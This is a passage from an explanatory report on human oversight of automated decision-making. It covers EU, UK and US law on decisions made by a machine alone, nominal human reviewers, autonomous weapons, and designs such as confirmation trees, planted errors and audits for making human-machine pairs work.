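One aviation rule comes closer to a ban. Airliners carry a system that detects an imminent collision and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, an air traffic controller told one crew to descend while its system was telling it to climb. The crew obeyed the controller. The other crew followed its own system and also descended, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. European rules now require pilots to follow the system even if a controller contradicts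 it. Once the pilots report the system's instruction, the controller may not try to change their path until they say the danger has passed. This briefly removes the controller from the decision but not the pilots, who may refuse a system instruction that would endanger the aircraft.

Laws against using a machine alone seem much more common than laws against pairing it with a person, although Crootof and colleagues collected examples and did not count laws. A likely reason is that legislators appear to have dealt with the public's fear of machines when they add a human reviewer, but may be blamed for the machine's next mistake if they remove one.

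### Rules against the machine alone

A rule that forbids a machine from deciding alone needs to specify which decisions it covers and how to test whether a person was really involved. If the test is weak, an organisation can comply by adding a reviewer in name only.

| Rule | Trigger | Test of human involvement | How a nominal reviewer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all relevant data | Record other factors beside the software's score without weighing them |
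| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same kinds of decision | Human involvement is "meaningful" | Document a brief review, since the Act sets no minimum time |
| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based solely or primarily on an automated system | Reviewer corroborates the system's output | Compare the output with the data that produced it |
| California privacy rules | Significant decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care | Reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | Give a qualified reviewer too many cases |
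| Colorado facial-recognition law | Government decision with legal effects | Reviewer has training and authority to alter the decision | Complete the training, then approve every match |

#### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a general ban on decisions made by a machine alone, with exceptions. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. For decisions that rely on a contract or consent, the person must be able to give their view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

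Article 22 covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, which gives agencies a reason to involve an official. Some scholars read "solely" to mean that even nominal involvement takes a decision outside the article. Official guidance from 2018 rejects that reading and says the involvement must be more than a token gesture.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown what those employees knew or were qualified to judge, and described their role as little more than symbolic.

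Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could lose the protection of Article 22, because the bank could say that a clerk had decided and SCHUFA that it had only done a calculation.

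The judgment extends a rule against decisions made by a machine alone to human-machine pairs in which the person nearly always defers to the machine. But the court gave no figure for "strongly", and frequent agreement between clerk and score proves little, because the clerk might have reached the same answers without the score. To find out how much the score matters, a court would have to compare the lender's decisions on similar applicants with different scores. If a lender adds income and employment to the form and records that a clerk considered them along with the score, its reliance on the score is harder to prove.

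Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier to automate decisions, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Among other changes, a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital-rights groups, says a draft compromise among EU governments dropped the proposed changes to Article 22. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own, so the final wording is not settled.

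#### The United Kingdom's change of approach

Britain has already relaxed the rule it inherited from the EU. Since the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force in February 2026, organisations have been able to make most significant decisions by machine alone. They must tell the person about the decision and let them give their views, get a human to intervene and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

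An organisation judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can add detail by regulation. Organisations now have less reason to add a nominal reviewer, because fully automated decisions are usually lawful. They are still exempt from the safeguards, however, if a reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful. The change also moves most human review to after the decision, so review mainly protects people who know how to complain.

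#### California's rule on dismissals

California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, became law on 30 September 2026 and will apply from 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output, and employers may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Employers must then tell the employee in writing that they relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision.

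National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent, when the personnel file shows that the employee was on legally protected leave. The employer cannot use the software's finding. The reviewer catches the error by checking the personnel file, which the software did not have.

But the Act lets the reviewer corroborate an output using the same data that produced it. If a faulty clock recorded the absences, a reviewer who reads the same timecards will confirm the mistake. Amin and colleagues model this kind of double-counting. An earlier version of the bill would have required an "independent investigation", according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed a worker's right to sue for damages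 and replaced most references to "workers" with "employees". They also removed the "deactivation" of workers, the kind of decision at issue in the Uber case, from the review requirement.

Employers can also argue that they did not rely "primarily" on the system, because the Act does not define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. The Act partly closes this gap by putting the burden of proof on the employer once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision. The penalty is $500 per violation. If, for example, a proper check costs $50 and a token one costs $1, the penalty alone makes the token check unprofitable only if the state catches at least about one violation in ten, although civil actions can also bring punitive damages. Unions can waive the Act in a collective agreement that protects workers in other ways.

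#### Other American rules

California's privacy regulations, whose duties on automated decisions begin in January 2027, set a stricter test for human review than SB 947 does, because the reviewer must analyse other relevant information as well as the system's output. A business whose reviewer does this is exempt from the duties. Another California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. AI can still advise the professional, so the law allows human-machine pairs but not full automation of these judgments.

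A reviewer's medical licence does not guarantee a real review. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help refuse more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Such refusals would satisfy a rule that only requires a doctor to make the decision.

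Other places regulate the effects of automated hiring and dismissal without requiring a person to decide. Illinois and Texas ban certain discriminatory uses of AI. New York City requires employers to publish a bias audit of tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, but it largely leaves employers to judge whether their tools do. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Outsiders could not tell whether each of the others had no such tool, had broken the law, or had decided that the law did not cover them because of their managers' role.

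### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

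Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft because it mentioned the overseer's competence, training and authority only in its preamble. Article 26 of the final Act makes these binding by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people who have all three, along with the necessary support.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. An agency could let software decide housing claims while an official watches for malfunctions, unless Article 22 or another law forbids it. Article 14 requires a design that enables overseers to catch errors, but not evidence that they do catch them. In Skitka's experiments, training about automation bias did not stop people from missing events, which is a reason to ask for such evidence. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires two people to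 verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Adding a second person did not help in Skitka's experiments, but separate verification should help if each person reaches a view before learning the other's.

These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Its institutions reached an informal agreement on 6 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, and the amendment took effect in July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, someone refused a benefit by software in the EU will have to rely mainly on data-protection law and national rules.

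### Green's case for institutional oversight

In a 2022 law journal article, Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm's output, and some require "meaningful" human input. The third kind at least requires more than a nominal reviewer. But Green argues that all three depend on people overseeing algorithms, which the evidence suggests they do badly.

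A Wisconsin case supports Green's warning that oversight rules can legitimise flawed tools. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing, although its maker kept the method secret. The court relied partly on judges' freedom to disregard the score, but it did not require evidence that they could tell when the score was wrong. It is unclear how often oversight rules legitimise flawed tools, because nobody can observe which tools courts and legislatures would have rejected if no person had been involved. Green also chose policies that call for oversight, so his sample cannot show how common such policies are.

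Green proposes to replace this reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports any planned human oversight. The public and a democratically accountable body would then have to review and approve the agency's case before it could use the algorithm. If tests showed that officials did not catch the algorithm's errors, the agency could no longer cite them as a safeguard.

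The first stage might have stopped Robodebt, because a trial on a few hundred old cases with known payslips would have exposed the fault in averaging. The second stage might not have, since the elected government wanted the scheme. Green's plan also asks agencies to justify using an algorithm but not to justify the human decisions it would replace. An agency whose officials make many errors could keep relying on those officials without submitting any evidence, which is the double standard Lobel objects to.

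### Autonomous weapons

Military rules draw the clearest line between a pair and a machine alone. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the target. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Weapons that select and attack targets without further action by an operator after activation are autonomous, even if an operator can stop them. A Patriot battery is therefore semi-autonomous when it needs its crew's approval to fire, and autonomous when it fires unless the crew intervenes.

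The directive bans neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons, but both must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets, as long as the operator decides which to attack.

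Proposed treaties also concentrate on machines that act alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding agreement that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). One reason for this focus is the moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill. Another is that a ban on semi-autonomous weapons would cover homing missiles, which armies have used for decades and few states would give up.

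This focus leaves out software that recommends targets to people. Crootof and colleagues point out that the Red Cross defines autonomy by whether a system selects and attacks targets, although a recommendation can be just as lethal. In *'Lavender'* (+972 Magazine, 2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that an Israeli system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told him that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the article, they knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined targets independently.

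If the officers' account is accurate, a treaty against autonomous weapons would not have covered these strikes, because a person approved each one. Reviewers who approve almost everything prevent almost none of the machine's errors, and their approval may make commanders more willing to rely on the list. Crootof has argued that law should treat weapons with only nominal human involvement as "effectively autonomous". But states would find such a rule hard to verify, because an inspector cannot tell from a weapon how long its operators think, and a software change could remove the approval step altogether.

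The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Members instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. They could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for landmines, but it would not bind countries that did not join.

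### Practical problems with a ban on pairs

A ban on human-machine pairs would have to define a pair, because even an official who adds up a claimant's income on a calculator is working with a machine. California's SB 947 excludes calculators, databases and spam filters from its definition of an automated system. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill's predecessor in 2025, partly because he said it burdened businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

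A ban on pairs also has to define which human actions remain legal. Engineers must be able to stop a faulty system, and claimants need appeals. In the EU, a country that let software decide claims alone with claimants' consent would still have to offer them human intervention under Article 22. The ban could allow this if the official decided the appeal from scratch, but an official who can see the software's reasons for refusing the claim would partly recreate the banned pairing.

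Organisations will also relabel what they do. Present rules give them a reason to describe a machine's decision as a person's, and a ban on pairs would give them a reason to do the opposite. An agency might call its officials "quality assurance staff" and say that the software decides, or call its software a filing system and say that the officials do. To detect this, regulators would need records of individual decisions and inspectors with the power to ask for them.

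A ban on partial automation can do harm even if nobody evades it, because organisations may move to whichever extreme is worse, as the ban condition shows. Large and small organisations may also move in opposite directions. In the earlier example, a ban led an agency that spends $1 million a year on officials to buy the more accurate system for $400,000. An agency half that size would also choose partial automation if it were legal. Under a ban, full automation would cost it $600,000, with the same $400,000 for the software and $200,000 for officials' time. That is more than the $500,000 it would spend on officials alone, so it would go back to using only officials. At these prices, only agencies that spend more than about $667,000 a year on officials would automate fully.

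Suppliers that can build a complete system would gain from this, and those that sell tools for officials would lose their market. If one supplier ended up serving most large agencies, it could raise its prices.

Pairing officials with software also produces information. When officials override the software, their reasons can reveal a new kind of tenancy or a fault in the data, and researchers can compare the official's and the software's answers on the same claims. An agency loses these corrections if it automates fully, and it learns nothing more about the software if it goes back to using officials alone. A ban on pairing could exempt research, but the exempt trials would preserve this information only if they recorded both the official's and the software's decisions.

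A ban on human-machine pairs is also hard to reverse, because an agency that had dismissed its officials would have to recruit and train new ones before it could restore the pairs. Suppliers of fully automated systems would also have a reason to oppose repeal. Rules that depend on international agreement take even longer to change. The 1968 road-traffic convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and an amendment that accommodates driverless cars took effect only in 2022.

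### Sunset clauses, licences and performance standards

A sunset clause ends a ban on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This is useful because software changes quickly. As it improves, human review becomes harder to justify, so a ban that was premature one year may be justified three years later, or the reverse if conditions change. But unless someone measures the human-machine pair, the person alone and the machine alone before the ban expires, legislators will vote on renewal knowing no more than they did the first time. A short expiry date may also lead organisations to wait for the ban to end instead of changing how they work.

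A licence requires approval before use, and a regulator can attach conditions, such as a maximum number of files per official or a duty to record every override. The US military's review of autonomous weapons works in a similar way. Licences allow a regulator to accept a human-machine pair in one agency and refuse it in another, which a general ban cannot do. They also take time and money, so they favour large suppliers. Because software may change after the regulator has tested it, a licence should specify which changes require a new test.

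Performance standards limit the harm and let the organisation choose how to divide the work between people and machines. A housing agency might have to keep wrongful refusals below a certain rate, whether officials, software or both decide. Nobody then needs to define a human-machine pair, and an organisation gains no legal advantage by adding a reviewer in name only. Regulators sometimes combine a standard with a licence, as they did with the accuracy targets for the diabetic eye test.

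Error rates are hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one decision in 1,000 contains a serious error, an agency would have to investigate about 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find none. The sample would have to include refusals, whose errors otherwise stay hidden. A sample from a normal year would also reveal little about the risk of another Robodebt, so the standard would need a separate limit on how long a fault can continue before someone stops the system. Licences are more practical for weapons, because an army can test how well a system recognises targets on a range, but no regulator can test it across a representative sample of wars. In bail, officials could easily count missed court dates, but a legislature would first have to decide how many of them justify jailing one person who would have turned up.

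## Redesigning the machine, the person's job or the organisation

To meet a performance standard, an agency that keeps both its officials and its software can change how it combines their answers, what the software does, what the officials do, or its training and staffing. Most tests of these changes compare the new arrangement with the old one or with an unaided person. Few of the designs tested have made a pair more accurate than the machine alone.

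### Two independent answers and a tie-breaker

In most pairs, a person sees the machine's recommendation and then decides. The hybrid confirmation tree keeps their judgments separate. A housing agency would use it like this:

1. An official decides the claim without seeing the software's answer, and the software decides it too.
2. If the two answers match, the agency adopts them.
3. If they differ, a second official decides the claim, and that answer is final.

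The software's answer therefore stands unless two officials independently reach the opposite one. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each official is right about 80% of claims and the software about 90%, and that their errors are independent. Of the software's 100 errors in 1,000 claims, the officials correct 64 (0.8 × 0.8 of them). Of its 900 correct answers, they spoil 36 (0.2 × 0.2). The tree makes 72 errors, 28 fewer than the software alone. If officials are right with probability *h* and the software with probability *m*, the tree's accuracy is

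*h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*m*

The tree is more accurate than the software as long as *m*/(1 − *m*) is less than [*h*/(1 − *h*)]², where *m* is the software's accuracy and *h* is the officials'. If officials are right 80% of the time, the tree is more accurate until the software is right about 94% of the time.

The first official and the software would disagree on 260 of the 1,000 claims, so the agency would need 1,260 human judgments. A vote among three officials, with the third voting only to break ties, would need 2,320 and produce 104 errors.

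Real errors are correlated, since a misleading payslip can fool everyone who reads it. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to six sets of recorded judgments, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree on all six sets.

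The same method does better than the usual way of giving advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with people who saw the AI's answer and made the final decision, using ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments. The tree did better in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, though in four the difference could be due to chance. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3).

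The gain came from the cases where the person and the AI disagreed, about a third of the total. The table applies the study's average rates to 100 cases.

| When the person and AI disagreed | Cases | Right with AI as adviser | Right with the tree | Right with AI alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI was right | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 | 21 |
| AI was wrong | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 | 21 |

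People who received correct advice that contradicted their own view adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas a tie-breaker who had never seen the advice reached the same answer as the AI 71% of the time. The tie-breaker was worse at rejecting the AI's errors, but those were less common. On these averages, the tree does about as well as the AI alone. The averages include some tasks at which people were better than the AI, such as judging whether book reviews were positive. The tree beat the AI by more on tasks where people with advice beat it, and narrowed the gap on tasks where they did worse.

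The tree needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. If a third of cases needed a tie-break, an organisation would pay for about seven extra judgments for each error it avoided. It could reduce the cost by giving routine cases to junior staff and reserving its best people for the disagreements. Compared with receiving AI advice, a first official of middling ability gained 9.7 percentage points when the tie-breaker was a high performer and lost 3.3 when the tie-breaker was a low performer. The tree also needs people who are reasonably good at the task. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time, people who saw the AI's prediction with an explanation or a statement of its accuracy sometimes did better than the tree.

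All these results come from combining answers people had already given in other experiments. In a working agency, the first official might take less care, knowing that the software was also deciding the claim, and the tie-breaker would know that the claim was disputed. When the first official and the software make the same mistake, nobody reviews the claim.

### Deciding who takes the case

Case-splitting uses fewer people than the tree because only one party decides each case. In the online test by Agarwal's team, it was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the machine alone, a small synergy. The danger is automating the wrong cases. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method in which experts grade a sample of the AI's answers by the standards they apply to their own work. The organisation then uses a rule to predict which answers will meet those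 standards, releases them and sends the rest to an expert.

The grading takes time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the released answers fail, an agency would need to grade 59 at random and find no failures. For a limit of 1%, it would need to grade 299, also with no failures. It would have to repeat the grading whenever the supplier changed the software or claimants' circumstances shifted.

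Software can also choose when to involve a person. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a maze that a language model and a person had to solve together. Each controlled one figure, and the game ended when either figure reached the exit. On every turn the model could move its own figure, ask the person to move in a suggested direction, or give the person the move without advice. The researchers varied the starting positions to control which figure was nearer the exit.

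Three of the four models could solve nearly every maze alone. They made the first move in 95% to 100% of games when they were nearer or the distances were equal. When the person was nearer, they gave the person the first move in 77.5% to 82.5% of games. The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of mazes alone, yet it involved the person less often when the person was nearer (42.5% of games) than when the distances were equal (55%). How often a system asks for help is therefore a poor measure of how well it works with people.

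When the person was nearer, choosing correctly could save two of seven moves, so here the pair could beat the machine alone. But the four players had co-written the paper, and the model could calculate from a map who was nearer. Housing software has no similar way to determine whether the official or the software is closer to the right answer.

Breaking a decision into steps is another way to divide work, and it suits some tasks better than others. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked facts with an AI that showed its reasoning step by step, along with the supporting documents. The pairs were right 66% of the time, compared with 70% for the AI alone. Seeing more of the AI's work did not make people good enough at correcting it to outperform the AI alone.

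### Confidence, refusal and a safe stop

Calibrated confidence seems more useful for allocating cases between people and software than for advising people. Vaccaro's team found in its 2024 review that displaying confidence made no significant difference, whereas the split of cases in Agarwal's test depended on it. A supplier can improve the software's calibration without improving its answers, by comparing its past probabilities with actual outcomes. The agency must pay to find out those outcomes, including for people it refused.

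Letting software decline some cases makes it more accurate on the ones it answers. One of the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed used ChatGPT 3.5 to judge 40 news headlines, half of them false. It labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines correctly. It labelled only three of the true ones correctly, called four false and answered "unsure" for the other 13. If "unsure" counts as a mistake, its accuracy was 52%. On the headlines it did judge, its accuracy was at least 78%.

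But the software left about a third of the headlines for the reader to judge, and nearly all of those were true. A reader who took "unsure" as a warning would have been misled. When software declines to decide a case, an agency should therefore send it to an official as an ordinary new claim, without the "unsure" label. Caution can also limit how much work the software saves. The chest X-ray software in the Danish test cleared less than 9% of the scans.

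When a person has no time to take over, the machine needs a way to fail safely by itself. Crootof and colleagues give the examples of a robot that stops moving or returns home. Some aircraft prevent pilots from overriding commands that keep the plane within its limits, because the pilots could not react fast enough. On American railways, Positive Train Control automatically stops a train to prevent an accident. A safe stop can make the pair safer than the machine without one, but the improvement comes from the machine and would remain if nobody were supervising.

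Stopping can be dangerous, as it is on a motorway. For a housing agency, the safest response to a suspected fault might be to keep paying existing claimants and suspend refusals and demands for repayment. The agency would then pay some people who did not qualify, so it would have to decide in advance how long it could afford to.

### Judging before seeing the answer

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research in which cognitive forcing, such as asking people for their own answers first, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when participants made separate decisions. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations helped only when checking one took less effort than solving the problem.

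The method has also failed. The same summary describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed how likely psychiatric patients were to be violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Forcing did not help in the heart-sound experiment either.

Where forcing works, it may also make people reject good advice. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, which would help explain why people in the ten data sets adopted only a third of the correct advice that contradicted them. In the trial by Everett's team, clinicians did slightly better when the AI answered first, though the difference could be due to chance. Forcing is therefore most likely to help when the machine is often wrong.

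People who answer before using AI can still do very well. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), participants guessed the answer to a question and could then switch to an answer from one of the AI systems on their team. People alone got slightly more than a third of the questions right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. The teams got 81.7% right. Always picking the right AI on the team for each question would have yielded about three quarters, so the teams showed clear synergy. Participants could choose between different AI answers, which an official with a single recommendation cannot do. The experiment does not show whether guessing first caused the gain.

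Cognitive forcing takes time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports from earlier work that the versions that reduced overreliance most were often frustrating or cumbersome to use. Officials with a daily quota would have an incentive to type any answer just to reach the next screen. A manager could detect this by checking whether their first answers were getting worse.

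### Planted errors, practice and rest

Airport security has used planted errors for decades. Software adds a weapon's image to the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test. This makes dangerous items seem less rare and lets screeners learn how well they are spotting them. In laboratory searches, Wolfe's group found that several other ways to stop people missing rare targets failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep catching targets when they became rare again.

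A housing agency could insert wrong recommendations in the same way, as long as it withdrew them before anyone lost a payment. This would also measure *s*, the share of errors an official catches, which agencies can rarely work out from ordinary records. If an official caught 30 of 100 planted errors, the true share would probably lie between about 21% and 40%. If the software is right 90% of the time and the official wrongly changes 2% of its correct answers, the pair is more accurate than the software alone only if *s* is above 18%. Planted errors could raise *s* above 18%, but they might also make the official suspicious of good recommendations, so the agency would have to track both effects.

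Practice without the machine addresses Bainbridge's worry that skills fade without use. Pilots do much of this practice in simulators, where mistakes harm nobody. Crootof and colleagues report that, after the 737 Max crashes, Boeing began to recommend simulator training for the plane when tests showed pilots using the wrong procedures in emergencies involving its automated flight-control system.

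Turning off the machine during real work is riskier. The captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain distrusted its new navigation system because of repeated glitches, and often ran it in a backup manual mode. That mode disabled safeguards, which contributed to the ship's collision with a tanker in 2017. The added errors are easier to calculate for an agency. If officials decided 100 of every 1,000 claims unaided and software decided the rest, the error rates in the earlier example would produce ten more errors. The agency could avoid some of them by comparing the officials' answers with the software's afterwards. The confirmation tree makes this comparison on every claim, so officials practise constantly, but nobody has yet tested whether this preserves their skill.

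Shorter spells of monitoring can also help. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline, which suggests that breaks would help a monitor catch about ten more targets in every 100 after the first half-hour. An employer who copied this schedule exactly would need two people for each post, unless the monitors could do other work during their half-hour off. Even with a rested monitor, the pair will outperform the machine alone only if the monitor also leaves its correct answers unchanged.

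### Keeping drivers attentive

A Level 2 car cannot drive safely alone, so the pairing should be compared with an unaided driver. IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) draws on a review of dozens of studies and recommends checking attention in several ways at once, since no single method is foolproof. A car might monitor the driver with a camera, detect small steering adjustments and measure how quickly the driver responds to reminders.

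If the driver's attention lapses, the car should show a brief visual reminder, then add sound or vibration, and finally use all three. If the driver still does not respond, the car should leave more space ahead and pulse the brakes. It should then switch on the hazard lights and slow to a stop, preferably on the shoulder. The driver would then lose access to the system for the rest of the journey, which gives drivers a reason to respond early.

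The researchers also wanted the driver to keep more of the work. They said a car should not change lanes by itself, and its steering assistance should accept small corrections without resisting or switching off. They warned that adopting only some of the measures could make a system more dangerous. At the time, no manufacturer had adopted them all.

The institute later turned its recommendations into tests. In March 2024 it rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The ratings compare how well the cars detect and respond to inattention, and do not measure crashes. Since insurers had found no convincing safety benefit from Level 2 over ordinary crash-avoidance features, good monitoring might only offset a danger that the system created. Cameras, lockouts and repeated alarms also reduce the convenience that is the main reason to buy the system.

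### Lessons from railways, reactors and medical devices

An attentive official can do little if a supplier has hidden the evidence or a manager has set an impossible quota. Crootof and colleagues present three sets of American rules as successful examples of regulating people and machines together. The table lists the main duties as of 2022.

| Field | Design and testing | Training and staffing | Records and review |
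|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | The equipment designer must fit controls, warnings and workload to the operator | Rules on training and plans to manage fatigue | Companies log hazards and write down what they assume people will do |
| Nuclear reactors | Certain permit applicants must submit a control-room design based on current human-factors research | The applicant must plan better operator training and emergency procedures | The regulator reviews designs with the help of a 563-page guide |
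| Some medical devices | The manufacturer must test whether the intended users can operate the device effectively | Guidance tells the manufacturer to consider user training | The regulator considers the manufacturer's evidence during certification |

The railway rules are the most detailed, covering where a warning appears and limiting a display to seven colours. A designer must give operators enough warning before they need to act, tell them what the automation is doing and why, and keep them involved for at least 30 minutes at a time. Requiring a company to write down its assumptions about people is especially useful, because an investigator can later compare them with what happened. If a housing agency assumed that officials would catch 60% of software errors, but they caught 20% in a test with planted errors, the agency would have to change the job or stop relying on the officials.

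The regulator specifies less for medical devices because the users and places vary more. A device that works in a quiet office may fail in a moving ambulance. Rules for housing software probably need the same flexibility, since a small town and a large city organise their work differently. But someone must still be responsible for the whole arrangement. The supplier could test the software with working officials before selling it. The agency could train its officials, set their caseloads and report errors to a regulator with the power to suspend the system.

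Managers also have to remove penalties for doing the job properly. Many American states require doctors or pharmacists to consult software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score does not replace a doctor's judgment, but a doctor who ignores a high score may face prosecution for overprescribing. Training doctors to recognise the software's errors will achieve little unless they can safely overrule the score.

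Crootof and colleagues do not compare accident rates before and after these rules, so they do not show how large the benefit is. The three industries also have expert regulators and failures that kill people, which justifies an expense that a small agency might not be able to bear. The rules make it more likely, though not certain, that an operator will improve on the machine alone, because they require companies to prepare for when the machine fails.

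### When redesign costs more than it saves

Crootof and colleagues concede that putting a person in the loop successfully may not be worth the regulation it requires. In the housing example, an agency using the confirmation tree needs 1,260 human judgments to prevent 28 of the errors that the software would make alone, or 45 per error. If a judgment costs $30, preventing one error costs $1,350. That may be worth paying to keep a family from becoming homeless, but not to avoid a one-day delay in a small payment. If errors overlap as much as they did in the six data sets, the agency would spend the money and end up with more errors than the software makes alone.

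Those who want redesign can reply that a person also provides resilience, explanation and a hearing. But an agency can provide some of these without involving a person in every decision. It can publish its reasons and consult the people affected before it adopts a system. Audits can find faults, appeals can give people a hearing, and compensation can make the agency pay for its mistakes.

Auditing a random sample takes far less labour than reviewing every case. Spending half an hour on every Robodebt letter would have occupied about 286 officers, but two could have checked a random sample of 100 letters a week. Comparing these with payslips would probably have exposed the fault in averaging within weeks. The audit would have protected the other recipients only if someone had the power to stop the letters, which is why Green wants institutions to be responsible for oversight.

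Appeals find errors that a small sample may miss, including errors in the cases of people with unusual circumstances. They work best when the official hearing them decides from scratch, can obtain new evidence and can suspend the original decision in the meantime. They do not help people who do not know that the agency has made a mistake. An agency could reduce that problem by sending every refused claimant a short, plain-language list of the facts it relied on, with a telephone number that an official answers.

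Compensation can give the agency a financial reason to prevent errors. If it had to pay $2,000 for each wrongful refusal, spending $1,350 to prevent one would save money. If it had to pay only $1,000, compensation would be cheaper than prevention, and the agency might choose to pay for its errors instead. The amount should therefore reflect the harm a refusal does to the family, including rent arrears and eviction. Because the agency pays only for errors that somebody discovers, someone else should choose which cases to audit.
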